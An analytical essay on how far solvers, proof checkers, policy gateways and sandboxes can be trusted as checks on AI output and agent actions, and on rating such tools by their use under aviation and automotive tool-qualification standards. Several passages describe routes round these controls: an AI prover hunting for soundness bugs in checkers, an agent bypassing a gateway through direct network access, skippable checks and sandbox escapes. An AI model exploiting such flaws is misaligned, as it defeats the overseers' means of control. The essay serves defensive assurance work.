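When the service became generally available, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers keep to the rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) gives a figure of "up to 99% accuracy". These claims are compatible because the guarantee applies to the logic in the second step, while the accuracy figure reflects possible errors in the translation before it.

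AWS acknowledges this in its documentation. Several models translate the same text independently, and the service reports the share that agree as a confidence score. Agreement doesn't prove the translation is right, since the models may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A VALID result also covers only what the service translated. In AWS's example, a student claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass as VALID.

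Four of the service's results depend on whether the rules and facts are consistent with the claim and whether they are consistent with its opposite. The last column below shows what would happen if the solver wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for one of these two checks.

| With the claim | With its opposite | Result | Result after one wrong "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | VALID | IMPOSSIBLE |
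| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | INVALID | IMPOSSIBLE |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | SATISFIABLE | VALID or INVALID |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | IMPOSSIBLE | No change |

A service that checks both a claim and its opposite against the rules is fairly robust to a single solver error. The error could make it approve an answer that the rules leave open, such as telling an employee that she is eligible when nobody has asked how long she has worked there. But an answer that the rules plainly contradict would come out as IMPOSSIBLE, which AWS tells customers to investigate. With the same error, a service that checked only the opposite would approve both answers. AWS attaches to each VALID result a scenario in which the claim is true, which suggests that its service checks both.

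AWS tells customers that if their rules are right and a test still goes wrong, the translation is the likely cause, because the solver's step is "mathematically sound". This is sensible advice on where to look first. The rules use true-or-false values, numbers and simple comparisons, which people have tested heavily in solvers for years, and language models misread sentences far more often than solvers fail on such formulas. But the claim of soundness holds only if the solver has no soundness bug that those formulas can trigger.

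### Using a solver to check what an agent may do

In March 2026 AWS released a second product, for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and allows or denies each one under the customer's policies. The customer writes the policies in Cedar, a small language for access rules, or describes them in English for a language model to translate.

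AWS's design is close to Meijer's proposal that a solver should approve each action, but AWS does the mathematical analysis earlier, when someone writes or changes a policy. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that an ordinary program, the Cedar engine, decides each request. The analysis checks for policies that allow everything, policies that can never allow anything, and rules that conflict. It can also compare an old set of policies with a new one.

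In AWS's example of why the comparison is useful, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition so that the block applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy is more permissive, although it is longer and looks stricter. It allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused. The analysis in effect checks for any request that the new policy allows and the old one refused. A wrong "unsatisfiable" result would lead the shop to believe that nothing had become more permissive.

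The same error does much less damage in the check for useless policies. That check tests whether a policy can allow any request at all, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" would flag a good policy as useless, and its author would soon notice. Anyone ranking a solver's bugs for a particular product therefore has to know what the product uses the solver to check.

The design also limits what an agent can do with a solver bug. The agent gives the Cedar engine values such as the size of an order. It never sends a formula to the solver, so it can't try thousands of odd formulas until one produces a wrong answer. Cedar also leaves out loops and other features that would make policies hard to analyse. An AI system that writes a zero-knowledge program has much more influence over the solver's formula, because the verifier generates it from that program. A solver bug that only odd formulas can trigger is therefore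 more urgent for a company that verifies AI-written programs than for one that uses AgentCore to limit its agents.

Researchers have also proved the deciding program correct. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a procedure, verified in Lean, that checks whether a proposed tool call is allowed, based on a reviewed policy, trusted information about the system and the history of earlier calls. The proof guarantees only that the procedure meets its formal specification, assuming the trusted inputs are accurate.

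AWS calls its gateway a single checkpoint that the language model can't circumvent, but the policies apply only to traffic that goes through the gateway. If the agent can open its own network connection or run a program that contacts the same service directly, the request bypasses the gateway. Something else, usually a sandbox, has to block those routes.

### What sandbox developers promise

Node.js has a module called vm that runs JavaScript with its own set of global variables. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns in bold that the module "is not a security mechanism" and that developers must not use it for untrusted code. A developer could easily mistake it for a sandbox because its name suggests a virtual machine. The project's threat model also trusts all the code Node.js is given to run, so code that reaches outside its vm context violates no security guarantee, and the Node.js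 team would not rate it as a vulnerability.

The vm2 library offered a way to run untrusted JavaScript inside the same process, which the Node.js developers had declined to offer. Researchers kept finding escapes, several of which received CVSS scores of 9.8 or 10. In July 2023 vm2's maintainers discontinued the library because they could not properly fix the latest escapes, though work on it has since resumed. Escaping from either vm or vm2 gives code much the same power over the surrounding program. Escapes count as expected behaviour in vm but as critical vulnerabilities in vm2 because only vm2's developers had promised to prevent them.

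Wasmtime runs programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format designed for isolation. Under Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?*, anything that undermines the sandbox is a vulnerability, and anyone unsure whether a flaw qualifies should report it as one. The rule covers only "tier 1" platforms and features, much as cvc5's safe mode covers only part of the solver. An adopter who turns on a lower-tier feature may be relying on a sandbox whose flaws Wasmtime's developers have not promised to treat as vulnerabilities.

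Wasmtime's policy also excludes wrong calculations that stay inside the sandbox. That makes sense if the sandbox exists to protect the machine from the program. But cvc5 has supported compilation to WebAssembly since version 1.0.3, so a cautious company might run it inside Wasmtime to judge an AI's work. If Wasmtime then miscalculated, cvc5 could report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution. Wasmtime's developers would treat this as an ordinary bug, and cvc5's developers would find nothing wrong with their code. The company could protect itself by checking the certificate outside Wasmtime.

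### What coding agents rely on

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on the user's computer and relies on the operating system to confine them. According to Anthropic's documentation, it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Any program that a command starts, such as curl, inherits the same limits.

The limits cover only shell commands. Anthropic warns that the agent's built-in file tools, the servers that give it extra tools and the scripts that users attach to it all run directly on the computer. To confine those too, users have to run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine. Even then, isolation "does not eliminate risk". An agent with network access can leak anything it can read, and one that can write to the project folder can change the code there. The settings allow both, so a user who reported either as a vulnerability would not be describing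 an escape.

The network filter has a similar limit. It checks the name of the site a program requests but does not inspect the encrypted traffic, so the user has to trust every approved site with whatever the agent can read.

Anthropic uses stronger isolation elsewhere. Willison reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that the Claude.ai website uses gVisor, which puts its own layer between a program and the Linux kernel, and that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a full virtual machine. He welcomed the details because sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how much to trust them.

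These methods differ in how much the confined program shares with the rest of the system. Code in a vm context shares a process with the program that runs it. A command confined by Seatbelt or bubblewrap has its own process but uses the computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the command escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. A flaw in the Linux kernel is therefore more urgent for someone who runs Claude Code under bubblewrap than for someone who runs Cowork.

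CVSS fits sandbox escapes better than it fits false proofs. FIRST lists sandboxes among the mechanisms whose failure changes Scope, so analysts don't have to argue about whether the harm crosses a boundary. Brossard's vector for the Collatz bug gives 6.3. With the rest of that vector unchanged, an escape that also exposed secrets and let the attacker shut down the machine would score 8.6, or 9.3 if nobody had to start the program by hand.

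The score rises because the attacker can do more kinds of harm, regardless of whether anyone can repair the harm. CVSS 4.0 has an optional attribute for recovery, but it describes how a system restores its services after an attack and doesn't affect the score.

### Which failures can be undone

The kinds of verdict differ in what they leave behind for someone to recheck.

| Verdict | What remains | What the adopter can do after a fix |
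|---|---|---|
| A proof assistant accepts a proof | The whole proof | Check it again with the repaired kernel |
| A solver answers "satisfiable" | An example | Put the values back into the formula |
| A solver answers "unsatisfiable" with a certificate | The certificate | Check it with a separate program |
| A solver answers "unsatisfiable" alone | The formula, if anyone saved it | Ask a repaired solver, which may not finish |
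| A sandbox contains a program | Logs, if the program could not reach them | Look for signs of an escape and assume the worst if the logs are unreliable |

Rechecking proofs often takes little computing time. Suppose a service accepted 30,000 proofs before its owner installed a fix, and each takes ten seconds to check. One processor can recheck them all in about 83 hours, and a hundred processors can do it in less than an hour. To recheck an "unsatisfiable" answer that came without a certificate, the owner needs the exact formula. AWS advises customers to log the rules behind each VALID result. If they also keep the translated question, they can run it through a different solver later. Users who want to recheck cvc5's certificates should also save the matching version of Ethos, since cvc5's developers name a particular Ethos release for each recent version of cvc5.

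Once an adopter learns of a working escape, the safest response is to stop running untrusted code in that sandbox until a fix is in place. A patch cannot retrieve a password that an escaped program has already sent to someone else, so anyone who suspects an escape has to replace the passwords and keys the program could have reached and rebuild the machine. They also have to distrust any verdict the machine gave after the escape, including comparator's, since leanprover guarantees comparator's verdicts only if the proof cannot escape. They have to recheck the proofs on a clean machine, using copies that the escaped program could not have altered.

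The urgency also depends on what the sandbox contains. Anthropic keeps credentials out of its sandboxes where it can, so that programs running inside can't steal them. If a virtual machine holds only public code and runs on a computer with no network connection, an escape from it may do less damage than a false verdict about software that controls a payment system.

A wrong verdict can be fully undone only until someone acts on it. Mathematicians who accept a false theorem can withdraw it a week later with some embarrassment. A company that trained a model on false proofs can find them by rechecking, but that won't remove what the model learned, so the company may have to return to an earlier copy. When a check decides what an agent may do, the verdict may take effect immediately. AWS gives the examples of an agent that refunds too much money and one that looks up one customer's data while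 serving another. A company can ask for the money back, but it can't undo the disclosure of the data.

A solver bug that could let through the second mistake needs as fast a response as a sandbox escape. The solver's developers can't know that anyone uses it this way, and they may announce the fix in a single line of the release notes.

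## How aviation and car makers rate a tool by its use

A solver's developers can't foresee every use people will find for it. The same is true of many of the compilers, code generators and code checkers that aircraft and car makers use, because outside suppliers write them for general use. Under both industries' safety standards, the user has to justify relying on the tool through a process engineers call tool qualification. Before trusting a tool's output without checking it, a company has to work out what would happen if the tool were wrong and gather evidence of its reliability in proportion to those consequences.

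ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. DO-178C covers software in aircraft, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools used to write and check that software. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* quotes the clauses that determine when a tool needs qualification. The clauses are similar, and they require qualification if a tool does some of the work the standard requires and nobody verifies its output.

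### Cars: impact and detection

ISO calls its rules on the subject "confidence in the use of software tools". Each rating applies to one use of a tool, so the same program can have different ratings in two departments of one company.

The user first rates the tool's impact. The impact is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The user then rates error detection by how confident they are that the company would prevent a malfunction or catch the wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything else gives TD3. A user who has no argument therefore gets TI2 and TD3, the worst combination.

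Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* and itemis' *Tool qualification* agree on how the two ratings combine into a tool confidence level (TCL):

| Tool impact | Error detection | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No qualification |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No qualification |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Qualification |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Qualification with the most rigour |

Reactive Systems rated its own testing tool, Reactis, by listing the ways it could malfunction. It rated the tool's impact TI2 in every use. Most uses had at least one possible error rated TD3, which was enough to put the whole use at TCL3.

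A user can qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 by showing that it has a record of reliable use or was built to a safety standard, by evaluating how its developers work, or by testing it. How strongly ISO recommends each method depends on how dangerous a failure in the car would be. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a team that qualified its existing formal verification tool by testing it on a subset of the possible cases, which the team considered sufficient.

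### Aircraft: what the tool replaces

DO-178C gives aircraft software a level from A to D according to how serious a failure would be, with A the most serious. The tool's own rating, its tool qualification level (TQL), depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
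- Criterion 2: the tool could miss an error, and the company also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other work.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the company relies on it only for the check it performs.

| How the company uses the tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To produce part of the software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
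| To check something and drop other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only to check something (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Lawford's table matches the one in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). TQL-1 is the most demanding level and TQL-5 the least, which is the reverse of the numbering for cars.

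Lawford explains criterion 2 with the example of a company that proves its code meets the detailed requirements, then argues that it no longer needs to test each unit of the code. The proof tool hasn't changed, but its rating goes up if the software is at level A or B. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of checks to catch errors, and the company has removed one.

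Moving from TQL-5 to TQL-4 adds 24 objectives to the original 14. A user can meet the TQL-5 objectives without any data from the tool's developer. At TQL-4, someone has to document everything the tool does, describe its architecture and verify that it meets its requirements. The developer is the obvious choice for this work, although DO-330 lets users fill gaps in the data for a commercial tool.

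The two standards can rank the same tools in opposite orders. Lawford's preliminary classification puts a safety analysis tool at TCL3, the strictest level for cars, but at TQL-5, the least strict for aircraft. It puts a code generator at TCL1 and TQL-1, which is the reverse. The code generator's low rating for cars presumably reflects later tests that would catch bad code. Its rating for aircraft is high because the code it generates becomes part of the software that runs in flight.

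### What the user has to do

According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), a tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification applies only to a specific application. Suppliers can help by providing a kit of documents and tests. But Pothon explains that no supplier can sell a tool qualified for every purpose, because each qualification covers one system.

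Under DO-330, the user writes down what the tool must do in the company's own process and tests it there. At every level, the user must also analyse how the tool's known problems affect those requirements. An aircraft maker that relied on Rocq would therefore have to go through Rocq's list of critical bugs, including those "unlikely to be activated by chance", and decide whether each one mattered for the new use. Pothon concedes that this may be hard without data from the supplier. Rocq's list is public, so the work is easier than for a tool whose maker keeps its bugs private.

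A company may reuse a tool's existing qualification as it stands only if the tool's version, requirements and environment are unchanged and the new use doesn't require a higher qualification level.

The FAA applies similar reasoning to software already in use on aircraft. A company that wants to reuse it in a new installation has to review the open problem reports for safety impact there, plan how to resolve the relevant ones, and check that the earlier approval was at a high enough level. If the company wanted to move code from a cabin display to the flight controls, it would have to reassess bugs that were tolerable in the display.

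Rating a tool by its use is very close to reassessing a proof assistant's old bugs when the assistant becomes a check on AI. CVSS environmental metrics involve a similar judgement, but organisations can leave them blank, whereas an aircraft maker has to show its reasoning to a certification authority.

### A checker that decides alone

Suppose a car maker has an AI system write code for a brake controller and a proof that the code is correct. If the proof checker accepts the proof, the code goes into the car without anyone reading or testing it. A soundness bug in the checker could let faulty code through, so the impact is TI2. Nothing else would catch the error, so detection is TD3 and the level is TCL3. The table compares this with other invented uses of the same checker.

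| Illustrative use | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician checks a theorem unconnected with any vehicle | TI1 | Any | TCL1 |
| The checker alone decides whether AI-written brake code is deployed | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Engineers also run tests that would probably expose faulty code | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| A dependable independent check covers every proof | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |

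For an aircraft, the checker would meet criterion 2 because the company has dropped its tests and reviews. For the most critical software, that means TQL-4, the second-lowest level. This looks too lenient for a checker that is the only safeguard. The level is that low because DO-178C assumes other checks remain.

The AI system is a tool as well. As a code generator it would meet criterion 1, and Pothon writes that qualifying such a tool takes about as much effort as the aircraft software itself. Nobody knows how to do that for a large language model. The company can avoid it by verifying the AI's output, and DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. The guidance raises four concerns, each of which applies to Lean:

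- Coverage: the checker has to establish everything that engineers would otherwise have verified. A proof covers only what the theorem states.
- Operating conditions: the user has to configure the checker properly, for example by rejecting proofs that rely on compiled code.
- Common causes: one error must not affect both tools. Separate teams and different technical methods help, while shared libraries are a risk.
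- Protection: the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the qualified one. Comparator's sandbox does this job.

### Why a second checker may not be enough

The car maker could try to reach TCL1 by sending every proof to a second checker and rejecting any proof on which the two checkers disagree. Lawford notes that, read literally, both standards seem to require no qualification for either tool in such a pair. He doesn't think the people who wrote them considered how different the two tools need to be.

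He gives an example from his own group, whose toolbox sends a table of software requirements to both PVS, a proof assistant, and CVC3, a forerunner of cvc5. He would not qualify PVS or CVC3, but he would qualify the toolbox, because both depend on its copy of the table. In Lean, every kernel relies on the theorem statement in the same way.

Shared code weakens the argument for TD1 because one checker can inherit another's mistake, as lean4lean did from the official kernel. Unrelated bugs are harder to deal with. The false Collatz disproof got past two separately written checkers by using a different bug in each. A review for common causes could have found the two programs quite independent and still missed the danger, because the bugs were connected only through the proof that used them both.

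Two independent checkers could reasonably justify TD1 if errors happen only by accident. If the proofs come from an AI that may search for flaws in the checkers, adding the second checker seems to justify TD2 at most, which leaves the company at TCL2. An assessor could disagree, since ISO defines these levels with the words "high" and "medium" and gives no probabilities. Testing the finished code would add more confidence than a third checker, provided the AI has not seen the tests, because a proof that exploits a flaw in a checker does not help faulty code pass a test.

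The second check also has to run every time. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for automotive software that lets developers run its rule checks themselves, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". The rules cover coding style and architecture, but the point applies equally to proofs. If an agent decides when to call the second checker, the company can't claim TD1 for it.

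### Accidents, fixed versions and paying customers

ISO's definitions refer to a tool's "malfunction", and nothing in them suggests that an opponent might supply the tool's input. DO-330's lowest level corresponds to an older rule that a verification tool must meet its requirements "under normal operational conditions", which do not include a proof designed to deceive the checker. Testing a subset of cases also gives much less assurance when whoever writes the next proof may be looking for a case outside that subset.

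A long record of reliable use has the same weakness. Under DO-330, a company can qualify a checker at TQL-5, keep its other checks for a while and record the results. If those checks never find an error that the tool missed, the company can propose dropping them and moving to TQL-4. This is a sensible way to learn about accidental errors, but when the checker is used with an AI prover, a clean record may only mean that the model has not found a flaw yet. A record from last year's model is also weak evidence that the checker will be reliable with a stronger one.

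Users could address this problem within DO-330, because they write the tool's operational requirements. They could require the checker to reject proofs designed to deceive it, and would then have to test that, starting with published exploits. No set of tests could show that the checker rejects every such proof, but the requirement would at least put the threat model into the document that assessors read.

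Frequent releases complicate tool qualification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the software verifier of that name, lists gaps between such verifiers and certification and calls tool qualification the most significant. DO-330 requires developers to use the qualified version, but research tools change quickly, and each release that alters a tool's capabilities may need qualifying again. Lean had four releases with soundness fixes between 22 July and 14 September 2026. A company that froze its version in June would have kept all the bugs those releases fixed, while one that updated each time would have had to assess four releases in under eight weeks.

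A company wouldn't necessarily have to start its assessment over each time the tool changes. The FAA asks for an analysis of what a change affects, and under DO-330 that analysis determines what to verify again. For a proof checker, much of the work could be automatic, because the company can rerun its accepted proofs and the known exploits on the new version.

Even an ordinary compiler can be expensive to keep. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers at MTU, which makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants, had to evaluate each new bug in their old compiler and sometimes change their code. Once the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could pay the supplier to check whether newly discovered bugs affected that version, or pay to qualify a newer one. MTU found neither option satisfactory and moved to the CompCert compiler.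 Volunteers who maintain a free proof assistant have no contract to check old versions for new bugs, a service that MTU's supplier could at least offer to paying customers.

### Formal tools that have been through it

*Qualification of PVS for Systematic Design Verification of a Nuclear Shutdown System* (Lawford, 2015) presents a nuclear-industry precedent for qualifying a proof tool. In aviation, NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that such tools had rarely been qualified, so the agency paid for trial runs between 2014 and 2016. One team simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a program that checks models of a system against its requirements. A parallel study for NASA did the same for two other analysis tools.

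In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), Wagner, Cofer and colleagues on the Kind 2 team also investigated a way to reduce the work of qualification. The large tool would write a certificate for each result, and only the small program that checks the certificates would need to be qualified. Of these precedents, this is the closest to a plan for qualifying proof checkers to evaluate untrusted output. It moves the effort to a much simpler program, but the user has to produce and check a certificate for every result.

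In 2015 CompCert's lead author, Xavier Leroy, was discussing with two aircraft manufacturers how its correctness proof might count towards qualification (Leroy, 2015, *How much is CompCert's proof worth, qualification-wise?*). It took until early 2026, and what the CompCert project called "a huge effort", for the compiler to be qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. AbsInt, which sells CompCert and a kit to support its qualification, announced this in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)*, published by Aerospace Innovations. Manufacturers can now use formal verification of the source code in place of some tests of the compiled program.

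CompCert's proof was checked in Rocq, so a proof assistant has already contributed to an aviation approval. But Monniaux and Boulmé assumed, correctly, that the people who wrote the proof had no wish to deceive anyone, so the approval is a poor precedent for proofs that an AI writes and nobody reads.

Brossard named DO-178C and ISO 26262 in his advisory on the Collatz bug, but gave no example of a company that uses Lean for evidence under either standard. The next edition of ISO 26262 could address AI more directly, but Omnex does not expect it until the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). The AI gaps that Omnex lists for the committees, such as training data and drift in neural networks, mostly concern AI inside the car.

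The main objection to copying these schemes is the amount of work they require. According to Pothon, DO-330 deliberately avoided "raising the bar" for verification tools, since stricter rules might have stopped people from using them. AI developers might likewise avoid proof checkers if each had to prepare an aviation-style dossier for a program that changes monthly. But most of the work is in gathering the evidence. Deciding whether a wrong verdict could do harm, and whether anything else would catch it, takes a few hours and requires nothing from the maintainers.
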